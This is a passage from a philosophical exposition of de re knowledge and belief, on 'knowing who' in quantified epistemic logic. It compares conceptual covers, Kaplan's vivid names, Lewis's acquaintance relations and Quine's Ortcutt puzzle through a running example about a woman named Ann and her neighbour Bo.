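Aloni proved that when only one cover is in use, the valid formulas are exactly those of ordinary quantified epistemic logic. Given a model with one cover, she builds an ordinary model whose individuals are the concepts in that cover. In each world, a concept has the properties its value has there, and a name refers to the concept whose value has that name there. There is only one such concept because a cover never picks out anyone twice. The same formulas are then true in both models. Conversely, any ordinary model is a model with a single cover, in which each concept has the same value in every world.

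In case C, the construction makes Bo and Dee the inhabitants. Bo is next door in both of Ann's alternatives, but has d1's face in one and d2's face in the other. This is case B with faces and names exchanged, so the logic gives no reason to treat knowing someone by sight as more genuine than knowing them by name.

Under any one cover, then, Hintikka was right that if you know of someone that they are the neighbour, you know who the neighbour is. Ann's remark is consistent only because she changes covers between "I've seen my neighbour" and "I don't know who she is".

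### What determines the cover

The definition of a cover is very permissive. By Aloni's formula, two people and four worlds allow eight covers (leaving out Ann, who is the same in all of them). In case A, only one of the eight, the cover by address, makes ∃x_n K_a N(a,x_n) true. This is a problem because, if the context could supply that cover, there would be someone whom Ann knew to be her neighbour, though she had heard only footsteps.

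Aloni allows such covers. She explains which covers hearers use by appealing to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers should be truthful and as informative as the situation requires, and to the assumption that hearers avoid changing covers without a reason. Under the cover by address, "There is someone whom Ann knows to be her neighbour" would mean only that whoever lives next door lives next door. Nobody would bother to say that, so hearers do not take the sentence that way.

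Aloni needs to allow such covers because of examples like this one from Bas van Fraassen. A college registrar, discussing a rise in fees, tells a student called Susan to ask for a larger allowance from home. Susan tells her mother, a successful artist, who says, "He must think I am rich!" Susan replies that she doesn't think he has any idea who her mother is. She accepts the remark once her mother explains what she meant, although the registrar thinks of her mother only as "Susan's mother". Yet the mother could not have said "He must think I am your mother". On Aloni's account, both remarks require a cover that includes "Susan's mother". With that cover, the remark about being rich is informative, but the other would mean only that the registrar thinks Susan's mother is Susan's mother.

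The choice of words matters too. People have to refer to themselves as "I", even if another description would fit the hearer's knowledge better. Suppose Ann, still in case A, pushes a note about the trumpet under Bo's door. Bo can complain to a friend, "The woman next door knows I play the trumpet." The landlord would mislead a stranger by saying "Ann knows that Bo plays the trumpet", because he could just as easily have said that Ann knows that her neighbour plays it.

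Aloni also discusses a story from Andrea Bonomi. Swann has found out that his wife Odette has a lover, and he plans to kill the man, whose identity he doesn't know. The lover is in fact the chief of the army. A member of the security staff learns of the plan and reports that Swann wants to kill the chief of the army, so the staff put Swann under surveillance and prevent a murder. The report was correct, and it was about a particular man. Aloni concludes that people can have de re attitudes without knowing, in any acceptable sense, who the person is. Swann knows who Odette's lover is only under a cover that includes "Odette's lover", and then he knows it trivially.

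So a context can always supply a sense in which Hintikka's requirement holds, but in some of these examples the requirement is empty. Leaving so much to conversation also has a drawback. On Aloni's account, "There is someone whom Ann knows to be her neighbour" has a true reading in case A, though nobody would have a reason to intend it. Anyone who thinks that the difference between cases A and B is a fact about Ann, whatever people may be saying about her, will find this too weak and will look for the difference in Ann's contact with Bo.

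### Does a cover have to include everybody?

A cover must pick out every individual in every world. In Ann's model, the cover by sight therefore needed a concept for d2, a person she has never seen. Dekker (2024) objects to this requirement in *Conceptual Windows Afford Views on Satisfying Individuals*, noting the odd result that if "the winning card" belongs to a cover, every world must contain a winning card, so everyone in the model knows that there is one. Likewise, the cover by address requires someone to live next door in every world, so the model cannot represent a newcomer who wonders whether the flat next door is empty.

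Dekker replaces covers with conceptual windows. A window is also a set of individual concepts, but it may leave people out, and a concept may have no value in some worlds. He keeps a weaker form of the rule against picking anyone out twice. If two concepts in a window have the same value in one world, they must have the same value wherever they have one, and if they have different values in one world, they must differ wherever they have values. A window by sight can then contain only "the woman on the landing", and a window by name only "Bo", taken from the letterbox. These windows are enough to make the de re formula true in case B by sight and in case C by name.

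His example is the eleven players of FC Barcelona in 2011. A team photograph, a list of names and the squad numbers are three windows on them. A spectator who sees number 10 score knows that number 10 scored, but may not know that Messi did. A leaflet that lists the names with the numbers shows her who is who under those two windows, but she may still be unable to match a name to a face in the photograph.

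Aloni included everybody because the inference from "the president of Russia is a spy" to "someone is a spy" would fail if the president were missing from the cover. Dekker handles this with a default window, nicknamed "God's window", which includes everyone who exists and is what an ordinary "someone" ranges over. Smaller windows work like the restrictions speakers make all the time. If we are talking about the Kardashians, for example, "the blonde" can refer to Khloé, although there are millions of other blondes. Dekker's version is more realistic for someone who has just moved into a building, and Ann's results do not depend on Aloni's stronger requirement.

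### Choosing the same person in every world

Later in his career Hintikka found another way to write de re knowledge, which Rebuschi and Tulenheimo (2011) develop in *Between De Dicto and De Re*. The quantifier stays inside "knows" but carries a mark that makes it independent of the knowledge operator:

K_a (∃x/K_a) N(a,x)

This means that we can pick one person who is Ann's neighbour in all of her alternatives. In case B we can pick d1, who is her neighbour in both worlds. In case A we would have to pick different people in different worlds.

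For knowledge, the marked formula is equivalent to ∃x K_a N(a,x), because the actual world is among the alternatives, so the person we pick exists there. For belief, it is weaker than the corresponding ∃x formula. Suppose Ann hallucinated the woman with the key and believes that this woman lives next door. The same woman lives next door in all the worlds that fit Ann's beliefs, so Ann's belief is about one definite person, unlike a belief that somebody or other lives there. But the woman doesn't exist in the actual world, so there is no one of whom Ann believes it. Rebuschi and Tulenheimo call such attitudes *de objecto*.

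If picking "the same person" means picking the same individual, as Rebuschi and Tulenheimo assume, we get the results for the cover by sight. If it means staying on one world line, the answer again depends on how we draw the lines, and "Bo" is as good a line as d1. In *Logical repercussions of world line semantics*, Tulenheimo (2017) uses one kind of quantifier for physically individuated world lines and another for lines that an agent individuates. Covers and windows differ from lines of the second kind in that they belong to the people who talk about Ann. Dekker stresses that the concepts in a window are public ways of presenting someone, which speakers can share without access to Ann's private thoughts.

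### One absolute sense of knowing who

If "knowing who" varies in this way, Ann can know of Bo that she is a neighbour without knowing who Bo is, as long as the two halves of the sentence identify people differently. Someone might still insist that knowing who a person is always means the same thing, whatever the purpose and whoever is asking.

That could mean knowing a single individual who fits in every alternative. Ann then does know who her neighbour is in case B, and her remark to her friend was a loose way of saying that she lacked a name and a few facts. This is hard to maintain in the case of the two cards. The ace of hearts and the card on the left are each a particular piece of card, and it is unclear why only one of them should count as the individual you must know to win. Dekker's default window does not settle this, because his definitions leave open which concepts belong in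 it.

The absolute sense could instead be knowing someone's public identity. On that view Ann does not know who her neighbour is in case B, and Hintikka's requirement is false, because she still knows of that woman that she is a neighbour. The formula ∃x K_a (x = n) would mean only that there is a particular person whom Ann knows to be her neighbour, not that Ann knows who her neighbour is. It is hard to say how much public identity is enough, and the case of Alphonse, who has a name and a history, shows that it may never be enough for every purpose. But all the valid inferences would stay valid, and we would have to give up only the English reading of one formula.

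## What must connect a knower to a person for the knowledge to be about that person?

Suppose Ralph believes that there are only finitely many spies and that no two of them are the same height. He can infer that one of them is the shortest and that the shortest spy is a spy, but he still has nothing useful to tell the FBI. If exportation were always valid, "Ralph believes that the shortest spy is a spy" would imply "Ralph believes of the shortest spy that he is a spy". So if one spy is in fact the shortest, there would be someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. Quine accepted exportation in 1956. Kaplan (1968), in *Quantifying In*, used the shortest spy to show that it would eliminate the difference Quine had called vast, between believing that there are spies and believing of someone that he is a spy.

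The same reasoning applies to neighbours. Ann could have worked out, before she saw the building, that her nearest neighbour would be a neighbour of hers. If exportation were valid for knowledge, she would already have known this of Bo, and cases A and B would hardly differ.

Ties, such as two neighbours living equally near or two spies being the same height, don't remove the difficulty, because we can choose a description that fits only one person. Kaplan points out that no two people are born at exactly the same time and place, so we can order all births by time, then by distance from a few fixed points, and speak of the spy who comes first. It also doesn't matter that "the shortest spy is a spy" is trivial. Ralph might believe that every member of the Communist Party is a spy without knowing any members. His belief that the shortest member is a spy would then be substantial, but still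 of no use to the FBI.

### Kaplan's three conditions

Kaplan proposed to define de re belief as de dicto belief plus a relation between a believer, a name and a person. He used "name" broadly, so that it covers descriptions. On his account, Ann believes of Bo that she is a neighbour if and only if some name represents Bo to Ann and Ann believes, using that name, that its bearer is a neighbour. A name represents Bo to Ann if it meets three conditions:

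- It denotes Bo.
- It is *of* Bo for Ann, meaning that Bo played a significant part in how Ann came by the name and came to believe that there is such a person.
- It is sufficiently vivid.

Kaplan explains the difference between denoting someone and being *of* someone by comparing names with pictures. A photograph of one identical twin may resemble both, but it is of the twin who stood in front of the camera. A police artist's sketch drawn from witnesses' descriptions is of the criminal, however poor the likeness. A sketch of Santa Claus based on a poem is of nobody, even if some man looks exactly like it. Denoting someone is like resembling them, while being of someone depends on causal history. "The shortest spy" denotes a particular man, but he had no part in Ralph's conclusion that there is a shortest spy, so the description is not of him.

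Vividness depends only on what is in Ann's mind. A vivid name is a collection of images, names and partial descriptions rich enough that, if someone matched it, we would say Ann knows or is acquainted with that person. Ann need not have seen the person. Kaplan remarks that a scholar may be better acquainted with Julius Caesar than with his neighbour.

Kaplan requires the knower's description to be vivid because of cases like Sherlock Holmes examining a body. "The murderer" denotes the murderer, and it is also of the murderer, because the murderer caused what Holmes is looking at. But Holmes has so far established only that there was a murder, and if there were someone he believed to be the murderer, we would expect an arrest. As evidence accumulates, his description may become vivid enough for him to have a belief about that person.

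In case A, Ann is like Holmes with the body. "The person next door" denotes Bo, and Bo's footsteps are part of the reason Ann believes that someone lives there. But the description isn't vivid, so Ann does not believe of Bo that she is a neighbour. Case C fails for the same reason, since Kaplan says that merely picking up someone's name is not enough to have that person in mind.

Case B may fail too, because Ann has had only one look at a woman with a key, and Kaplan says his analysis requires "quite a solid conception" of a person. He could lower the standard, since he allows vividness to vary with people's interests and thinks weaker versions of his relation are worth studying. But if a glimpse is enough, it is hard to see why hearing a voice is not. In the lecture notes *Kaplan*, Cohen (2008) describes talking to someone on the phone and thinking, "You sound like Lauren Bacall." Cohen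 has no vivid name for the caller but clearly believes something of her.

The conditions explain the difference between Sally and Brenda. Sally's description, "the person at Disneyland", denotes Bill but is not *of* him, because he had no part in her reasoning. Brenda, however, was watching him. Nelson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers this the best version of a Fregean account but doubts that it is Fregean, because the requirement that a name be *of* someone introduces a direct relation between a mind and a thing.

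Kaplan later loosened his requirements. In 1968 he did not accept that he could acquire beliefs about the first child of the twenty-second century by naming it "Newman 1". According to Cohen, Kaplan argued in a later paper, "Dthat", that one can assert something of the first child born in the twenty-first century by using a special term for it. Cohen thinks this is a sleight of hand.

### Lewis's relations of acquaintance

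Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, kept a causal requirement but dropped vividness. His list of people he could have de re beliefs about included his acquaintances, public figures, the famous dead, authors he had read, strangers face to face with him, and strangers he was somehow tracing, such as the driver of the car ahead or a spy who had left many legible traces.

In all these cases, Lewis says, his own states depend extensively on the other person's, in a way suited to transmitting information reliably, though the information can be wrong. He calls this a relation of acquaintance. Causal influence alone is not enough. A stranger might give you one cold after another and cause the traffic jams that make you late, and you would still have no beliefs about that stranger in particular.

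Applied to Ann, the account works as follows. She believes of Bo that Bo is a night owl if

- Bo is the one person Ann hears through the wall,
- Ann believes that she hears exactly one person through the wall, and that this person is a night owl, and
- hearing someone through the wall is a relation of acquaintance.

The causal link is thus part of how Ann thinks of Bo, whereas for Kaplan it is a further condition on the name.

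The account excludes Sally, whose states do not depend on Bill's at all. It is less clear whether it excludes case A. Ann can certainly get information from footsteps and a radio, such as when Bo is at home and when she goes to bed. She would have little information after one evening but may have a great deal after a month, and would then be like someone following the car ahead, who knows how the driver drives but not what the driver looks like. Lewis would presumably count this as de re belief, although Ann could not recognise Bo in the street. He thinks it is often vague whether a belief is de re, and that context settles only part of the vagueness.

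If hearing does count, the formula ∃x K_a N(a,x) can be true in case A, because the person Ann hears is next door in all her alternatives. A conceptual cover by address had the same effect. Lewis's account is stricter, because the description "the person next door" would not be enough if Ann knew only from her lease that the flat had one tenant.

### Burge on irreducibility

Kaplan and Lewis both reduce de re belief to something else. Lewis concludes that de re beliefs "are not really beliefs" but states of affairs that depend partly on what a person believes about themselves and partly on how that person is related to others. Tyler Burge argued in "Belief De Re" (1977) that de re belief cannot be reduced to de dicto belief.

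Suppose you see a man approaching through fog. You may believe of him that he is wearing a red cap, although you can't see him well enough to describe him in a way that fits only him. You could think of him as "the man over there", but "there" picks out a place only because of where you are and where you are looking. You may have no description of the place that would identify it for someone who wasn't with you. Which man you are thinking of therefore depends on your situation as well as your concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* notes that, when Burge was writing, it was widely believed that context-independent descriptions and concepts could replace context-dependent devices like "there".

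One reply is to allow descriptions that mention the thinker, such as "the man I am looking at". Lewis's relations work in this way. A follower of Burge can answer that a belief can be about someone without the thinker having such a description. A small child who has never thought about her own eyesight can believe of the man in the fog that he has a red cap, and her belief is about him because she sees him.

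On Burge's view, case A depends on how Ann uses the noises. If she only infers from them that the flat has an occupant, which is the minimum we assumed, her belief concerns whoever lives there and is de dicto. But suppose she follows the footsteps across the next room and thinks, "Now she's in the kitchen." Here "she" refers to the person Ann is hearing, just as "he" might refer to the man in the fog. Ann then has a belief about Bo, even if Bo has made no more noise than before.

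### Could any description do?

Some philosophers count the belief that the shortest spy is a spy as a de re belief about that person. Chisholm (1976), in *Knowledge and Belief*, called this position latitudinarianism. Ernest Sosa had defended it in 1970. On his definition, you believe of a person that they are F if and only if you believe that α is F, for some term α that denotes that person.

Zyglewicz (2022) explains in *Associative Exportation* that this definition is attractive because it uses only belief and denotation, which any theory needs anyway, and because it shows how de re belief is connected to de dicto belief. It also avoids the notion of acquaintance, since every proposed definition of acquaintance has met with counterexamples.

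Latitudinarians accept that it is odd to say that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, but they say the statement is true and only misleading, because people would expect Ralph to know more. Howard Burdick compared it to a man who claims to know something about the oldest spy and, when asked what, answers that the oldest spy is a spy. Burdick would call the man a buffoon, but was not sure he was "an ungrammatical buffoon".

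On this view, Sally believes of Bill that he is happy, just as Brenda does. In case A, Ann knows of Bo that she is a neighbour. Ann would know this even without the noises if the letting agent had told her that exactly one person lived next door.

Unrestricted exportation has a worse consequence in Ann's model, where exactly one of two candidates, Bo and Cy, lives next door. Ann knows that the candidate who lives elsewhere is not her neighbour. That candidate is Cy, so by unrestricted exportation she knows of Cy that he is not her neighbour, even though, for all she knows, the footsteps are his. A latitudinarian can reply that she knows this of Cy only under the description "the one who lives elsewhere", and that a report that omits the description is bound to mislead. But then we learn very little from such reports about what Ann knows.

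### Kripke and the Eiffel Tower

Saul Kripke (2011) argued that latitudinarianism has consequences far stranger than the shortest spy. Tayebi (2019), in *Against Kripke on Unrestricted Exportation*, sets out the argument. Ralph believes that Philby, the British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union, is a spy. Like everyone else, Ralph also has at least one false belief. Let it be that it is raining. Now consider this description:

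the thing that is Philby if it is raining, and the Eiffel Tower if it is not

Kripke's example uses a description that denotes Philby if it is raining and the Eiffel Tower if it is not. Ralph believes that Philby is a spy and that it is raining, so he would agree that the thing described is a spy. But it is not raining, so the description denotes the Eiffel Tower. By unrestricted exportation, Ralph would then believe of the Eiffel Tower that it is a spy. The same argument works for any other object, so he would have such beliefs about more or less everything. Kripke thinks it doesn't help to call these attributions true but misleading. It would be strange for a language to contain such misleading expressions, and Ralph's belief is plainly about Philby.

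Tayebi replies by distinguishing two ways of using a description. At a party, Ralph might say "the man drinking a martini is a spy" about Philby, who is actually drinking water. Ralph uses the description only to pick out Philby. If we use Kripke's description the same way, we export a belief about Philby. If we mean "whatever fits the description", Tayebi says, we have misreported Ralph, who has no such general belief.

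It is this last step that I'd question... 

It is raining in every world that fits Ralph's beliefs, so in each of them whatever fits the description is Philby, who is a spy. In a possible-worlds model, then, Ralph does believe that whatever fits the description is a spy. Tayebi considers this objection and answers that the case would then be another version of the shortest spy, but the latitudinarian would still have to say that Ralph has the belief about the Eiffel Tower.

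Zyglewicz accepts Kripke's argument and changes the rule. He borrows an idea from Sosa's later work, that people group the descriptions they take to fit the same individual. Some descriptions in a group rest on others. Ralph, for example, accepts the one about the rain only because he already believes that Philby is a spy. The basic descriptions, those that do not rest on others, determine whom the group is about, and exportation yields a belief about that individual, who in Ralph's case is Philby. Acquaintance is not necessary, and a belief can be more or less strongly about someone, because a group may have many basic descriptions or only a few. In case A, Ann has little more than "the person next door" and "the person making that noise", so her belief would be about Bo, but only weakly.

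Kripke's argument depends on a false belief, so it does not carry over to knowledge. Ralph cannot know that the thing he describes is a spy, because that thing is the Eiffel Tower. The problem with Cy, however, applies to knowledge without modification.

### Quine's later view and the detective

Quine gave up exportation. Burdick (1991) reports in *A notorious affair called exportation* that an argument made by both Hintikka and Robert Sleigh persuaded Quine that exportation left no significant difference between de re and de dicto belief. In "Intensions Revisited" (1977), Quine adopted Hintikka's requirement that the believer have an opinion about who the person is. But he thought that what counts as knowing who someone is depends entirely on the situation, so he concluded that de re belief makes sense only relative to a context.

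On this view, the answer in case A depends on why someone is asking. If Bo wants to know whether anyone has noticed her late nights, Ann's evidence about the person next door may be enough. If a police officer wants a witness who can identify the tenant, Ann's evidence is not enough.

On Schwarz's account in *Epistemic Counterparts 2*, "Ann believes that Bo is F" is true if Bo plays some suitable role and Ann believes that whoever plays that role is F. Which roles are suitable depends partly on context. Simple roles are more suitable than contrived ones, which rules out Kripke's description. A role is also more suitable if Ann connects it with many others, or if the conversation has made it salient. Roles that would make the report trivial are usually unsuitable.

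Schwarz doubts that causal contact is what matters. His example is Mary Harshbarger, who saw a dark figure coming through the woods and took it for a bear, when it was her husband, Mark. People discussing that incident can truly say that Mary believed Mark was a bear, but people discussing how the marriage changed over the years can't, although Mary's contact with Mark in the woods was the same.

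In case A, "the person Ann hears through the wall" is a simple role, but Ann connects it with almost nothing else. When talking with a friend about the noise, Bo can say, "The woman next door thinks I never sleep." In a conversation about who has met whom, the same remark would be misleading or false.

In *Epistemic counterparts 7*, Schwarz raises a harder case for his own account. A detective has concluded that a murderer probably comes from a certain mountain village. She knows little about the village but believes that all its inhabitants are poor peasants. You live there, but she has never heard of you. Still, "The detective thinks you are a poor peasant" and "The detective thinks you might be the murderer" both seem true.

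It is hard to find a role that connects her with you. "The fortieth oldest villager" won't work, because she may not know that the village has forty inhabitants. A role like "the oldest innocent villager" gives the wrong result, because you would then be innocent in every world that fits her beliefs, and she could not think that you might be the murderer.

Schwarz's solution is easier to see with two people. Suppose the detective learns that the village has two bakers, both old. They are you and Bob. Every world that fits her beliefs contains two bakers who correspond to the two of you, but nothing determines which of them is you. Schwarz considers both ways of pairing you and Bob with them. The detective believes that you are old if you are old in every such world on both pairings. She thinks that you might be the murderer if you are the murderer in at least one such world on at least one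 pairing. If she is sure there was only one murderer, no pairing makes both of you guilty in the same world, because each pairing matches you and Bob with different bakers.

Ann could be in the detective's position. If the letting agent had told her that two nurses lived next door, either of them could say, "Ann thinks I'm a nurse." Ann would have no causal contact with the speaker and no description that distinguished the two. Kaplan and Lewis must say that such a report is either false or not really de re.

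### Reports and thoughts

In *The Reference Book* (2012), John Hawthorne and David Manley use reports like these to argue against any requirement of acquaintance. Openshaw's *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports* presents the argument as a conflict between three claims about singular thoughts, which are thoughts about a particular individual rather than whoever fits a description.

- Harmony: a report such as "The Queen believes that Bond is a hero" is true only if the Queen believes something whose content involves Bond himself.
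- Sufficiency: believing such a content is enough for having a singular thought about Bond.
- Constraint: a singular thought about Bond requires acquaintance with him.

Openshaw illustrates the conflict with a story. The Queen wants to honour a spy and asks her assistant, M, to choose among the best agents on six continents. M rolls a die to pick the continent, gets Asia, and finds in the files that Bond is the best agent there. She tells the Queen only that she has selected a spy. At the ceremony, which the Queen does not attend, M says that the Queen believes that Bond is a hero, and this seems true. By Harmony and Sufficiency, the Queen has a singular thought about Bond, but she is not acquainted with him in any ordinary sense. Hawthorne and Manley examine many such cases and conclude that Constraint is false, because a requirement loose enough to allow them all would explain nothing.

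Openshaw replies that the argument has consequences they seem unwilling to accept. Suppose a blogger called Alice, who has never heard of any particular philosopher, writes that all philosophers are engaged in a worthless enterprise. Phyllis, a philosopher, reads the post and says, "Alice believes that I am engaged in a worthless enterprise." Her report is also true. If true reports always implied singular thoughts, Alice would have one about every philosopher in the world, and the distinction between singular and general thoughts could disappear.

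He therefore gives up Sufficiency as a general principle. In his view, "believes" stands for different relations in different contexts, some of them very undemanding, but whether someone has a singular thought does not vary with the context. A philosopher can then accept M's report and Phyllis's remark and still require acquaintance for singular thoughts. Others keep acquaintance in other ways. François Récanati, for example, regards it as a norm that people's thoughts may violate. Openshaw's solution weakens part of the original evidence for acquaintance, which was the oddity of the report about Ralph and the shortest spy. If true reports do not always reveal singular thoughts, false reports are weaker evidence that such thoughts are absent, and a defender of acquaintance has to rely more on what singular thoughts enable people to do.

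Bo may therefore be right that the woman next door thinks she never sleeps, but this leaves open whether Ann has a thought about Bo in particular. One way to find out is to ask what would happen if Cy took over Bo's flat. If Ann has listened for a month, she might notice heavier footsteps and a different radio station and wonder where the other person has gone. In that case she was keeping track of one individual, and Lewis would have good reason to say that she knew things of Bo. In case A as we described it, Ann would have taken anyone's noises the same way, so she would not notice the change and would have no belief about the previous tenant to give up. That is a good reason to keep ∃x K_a N(a,x) false in case A, even though it was Bo she heard.

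## What if someone knows the same person in two ways without realising it?

In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, Quine imagines that Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat several times in suspicious circumstances and thinks he is a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a grey-haired man, a pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. He is sure that this man is not a spy. Ralph does not know that the two are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Quine asks whether Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy.

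### Quine's argument against quantifying in

If we say that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy, we have to accept that Ralph believes something he sincerely denies, since he will tell you that Ortcutt is no spy. We might say instead that Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and does not believe that the man seen at the beach is one. Both statements can be true, but only because they depend on how the man is described, and Quine argued that neither then relates Ralph to the man himself.

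This is a problem for "there is an x such that Ralph believes that x is a spy", because the variable x comes with no description. Nelson explains why in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The sentence is true only if some individual satisfies the condition "Ralph believes that x is a spy", and an individual either satisfies a condition or doesn't, however he is described. But Ortcutt seems to satisfy this condition when described as the man in the hat and to fail it when described as the man at the beach. Quine concluded that the condition makes no sense.

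Aloni recounts that Quine compared belief with quotation. "Cicero" has six letters and "Tully", another name for the same Roman, has five. But it doesn't follow from the first fact that there is an x such that "x" has six letters, because "x" in quotation marks is only the 24th letter of the alphabet.

The comparison goes too far, because in possible-worlds models a variable stands for a person without any description, even inside "believes" or "knows". Two descriptions of Ortcutt may not be interchangeable there, but the formula with the variable can still have a definite truth value. Quine's story is still a problem for these models, because they allow only one answer to whether Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy.

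### The voice and the stairs

Suppose Ann has listened to the voice next door for a month, long enough that she would notice if somebody else moved in. She knows of the person with that voice that this person is a neighbour. Ann has also chatted with Bo on the stairs, but doesn't know where Bo lives. The wall muffles the voice, and Ann has not realised that it is Bo's.

Ralph believes of Ortcutt both that he is a spy and that he is not. Ann cannot be in that position with knowledge. If she knew of Bo that she was a neighbour and also knew of Bo that she was not, both would have to be true. Her case gives rise to a different pair of reports:

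- the positive report: Ann knows of Bo that she is a neighbour.
- the negative report: Ann does not know of Bo that she is a neighbour.

Either report can sound right, depending on the conversation. Bo might give the positive one after Ann has banged on the wall for the third time. The landlord might give the negative one after hearing Ann ask Bo on the stairs whether she was visiting someone. In form, this pair is worse than Ralph's, because one report denies the other, whereas someone can hold two conflicting beliefs.

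With rigid variables, the reports cannot both be true. If x stands for Bo, they become K_a N(a,x) and ¬K_a N(a,x), which contradict each other. Introducing Bo separately in each, as in ∃x (x = Bo ∧ K_a N(a,x)) and ∃x (x = Bo ∧ ¬K_a N(a,x)), doesn't help, because only one person is Bo in the actual world.

A model with two worlds shows where the difficulty comes from. Bo is d1, and Ann cannot tell u1 from u2.

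| World | Person next door, whom Ann hears | Woman on the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| u1 (actual) | d1 | d1 |
| u2 | d2 | d1 |

Here the negative report is true and the positive one false, since d1 does not live next door in u2. Redrawing u2 with d1 next door and d2 on the stairs would reverse both results. But we cannot put d1 both next door and on the stairs in every alternative, because Ann would then know that the person she hears is the woman on the stairs.

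The principle is that if x is y, Ann knows that x is y. Aloni credits the logician Alonzo Church with the point that this principle causes paradoxes even without names or descriptions. If it held for belief, King George IV would have to recognise anyone he met a second time. And if his beliefs were consistent, he could make one person into two by believing that they were two. This second absurdity doesn't arise for knowledge, because whatever someone knows is true. But the rigid models also imply that if x is not y, Ann knows it, so she could never mistake Bo for Bo's twin.

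### Replies on which one way is enough

Quine wanted to keep saying that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. He retained the notional sense of believing, in which Ralph is related to a proposition, and held that quantifying into it is nonsense. He then treated the relational sense as a relation between three things: Ralph, Ortcutt and the property of being a spy. Ortcutt's name is now outside the belief, so any other name for him can replace it without changing whether the report is true.

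At that time Quine still accepted exportation. Ralph's belief about the man in the hat therefore yields a relational belief, of Ortcutt, that he is a spy, and his belief about the man at the beach yields one that he is not. Quine accepted that Ralph has both beliefs but denied that they imply a belief, of Ortcutt, that he is a spy and not a spy, which is the only one that would make Ralph illogical.

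This way out requires two beliefs that we can refuse to combine. Ann's case involves only one relation, which either holds between her, Bo and the property of being a neighbour or does not. It holds, by exportation from what she knows about the person she hears, so the positive report is true and the negative one false. We can still say, notionally, that Ann does not know that the woman on the stairs is a neighbour, but for Quine this statement is not about Bo. Ann also knows that the person she hears is the person she hears. If we export both terms, it follows that she knows, of Bo and Bo, that they are identical. The principle that if x is y, then Ann knows that x is y, is therefore true of Bo, but it is of no use to Ann.

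Kaplan reaches the same results without a new primitive relation. On his rule, Ann knows of Bo that she is a neighbour if Ann knows this under at least one suitable name for Bo. Suitability involves vividness and a causal link to Bo. "The person I hear through the wall" is suitable if a month of listening has made it vivid enough. The rule also explains why Ralph is not illogical. He believes that the man in the hat is a spy and that the man at the beach is not, and these two beliefs use different names for Ortcutt.

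Kaplan's approach has the advantage that it allows us to state Ann's ignorance as ignorance about Bo. Compare:

- There is no suitable name for Bo by which Ann knows that she is a neighbour.
- There is a suitable name for Bo by which Ann does not know that she is a neighbour.

The statement beginning "There is no" denies the positive report and is false. The other statement is true because of the description "the woman on the stairs". The landlord must have meant this weaker statement, although nothing in his words indicated it. The identity principle is again trivial, because Ann can use one name twice. The principle fails if each variable instead carries its own way of representing Bo, as in the systems Aloni uses to reconstruct this kind of view.

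Neo-Russellians agree about the two reports for another reason. On their view, a name contributes only its bearer to a proposition, so there is just one proposition that Bo is a neighbour, but Ann can grasp it under two guises. She accepts it when she thinks of Bo as the person she hears, but not when she thinks of her as the woman on the stairs. Knowing the proposition under one guise is enough for knowing it, so the positive report is true and the negative report is false, even though Ann would sincerely tell Bo on the stairs that she didn't know where Bo lived.

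On this view the identity principle is true outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Lois Lane, who does not realise that the reporter Clark Kent is Superman. A naive Russellian counts the belief that Superman is Clark Kent and the belief that Superman is Superman as the same belief. Lois surely has the second, so she also has the first.

It is then hard to say what Lois is ignorant of. Not knowing that the names "Superman" and "Clark Kent" belong to the same person doesn't seem to fully explain her confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a two-year-old with no concept of a name doesn't know this either, but may not be confused about who Superman is. In Ann's case there may be no names, only a voice and a face. Neo-Russellians have to locate the ignorance in the guises.

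Williamson, in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, notes that formal models of knowledge ignore many differences in how people think of things, while everyday reports of knowledge seem sensitive to them. Some recent theories of meaning threaten this contrast because they make the reports less sensitive than they seem. If neo-Russellians are right, a logic in which Ann automatically knows that x is y is not wrong about the words "Ann knows that x is y". But it leaves out guises, the ways people think of things, which we need to explain what they do. In one of Aloni's examples, a man sees a woman in danger across the street and does not realise that he is talking to her on the phone. He might say that the woman he can see is in danger, but he would not tell the woman on the phone that she is. A neo-Russellian has to say that he believes, of the woman on the phone, that she is in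 danger, and that he does not warn her because he believes it under the wrong guise.

### Replies on which the way has to be chosen

Aloni's answer to whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy is "It depends". She gives each variable a conceptual cover, a set of ways of identifying people that picks out each person exactly once in each possible world. "The man in the brown hat" and "the man seen at the beach" cannot belong to the same cover, because in the actual world both pick out Ortcutt. We therefore have to change covers to report both of Ralph's beliefs. Aloni thinks the story still puzzles people because Quine makes both ways of identifying Ortcutt equally prominent, so the reader has to choose between them for every sentence.

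For Ann we can use a cover by hearing, h, which contains "the person Ann hears", and a cover by sight, s, which contains "the woman on the stairs". Each also needs a concept for whoever is left. The two reports become:

∃x_h (x_h = Bo ∧ K_a N(a,x_h)) and ∃y_s (y_s = Bo ∧ ¬K_a N(a,y_s))

Both are true at u1. "The person Ann hears" picks out d1 in u1 and d2 in u2, and that person lives next door in both worlds. "The woman on the stairs" picks out d1 in both worlds, but d1 does not live next door in u2. The identity principle holds within one cover, since two concepts in a cover that pick out the same person in any world are the same concept. It fails across covers, because x_h and y_s pick out the same person in u1 but not in u2.

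Aloni objects that Kaplan's rule makes suitability depend only on the believer's state. She argues that it also depends on the conversation, and that the Ortcutt story is evidence that one suitable representation is not always enough.

Wesley Holliday and John Perry also work with ways of identifying people, but they keep variables for people rigid and add separate variables for roles. A role is something that a person plays in somebody's life, such as being the person Ann hears. Formally it is an individual concept that may have no value in some worlds. To state the positive report, we need a role r:

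Plays(Bo, r) ∧ K_a ∃y (Plays(y, r) ∧ N(a,y))

The condition is that Bo actually plays a role r, and that in all of Ann's alternatives somebody plays r and is her neighbour. It holds if r is the role of the person Ann hears and fails if r is the role of the woman on the stairs. If the context supplies a particular role, either report can be true, depending on the role. If a report requires only some role of the right kind, the positive report is true and the negative one false, as on Kaplan's rule.

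The identity principle stays valid for the variables that stand for people, so the logic of identity doesn't change. What Ann lacks is the knowledge that one person plays both roles:

K_a ∃y (Plays(y, voice) ∧ Plays(y, stairs))

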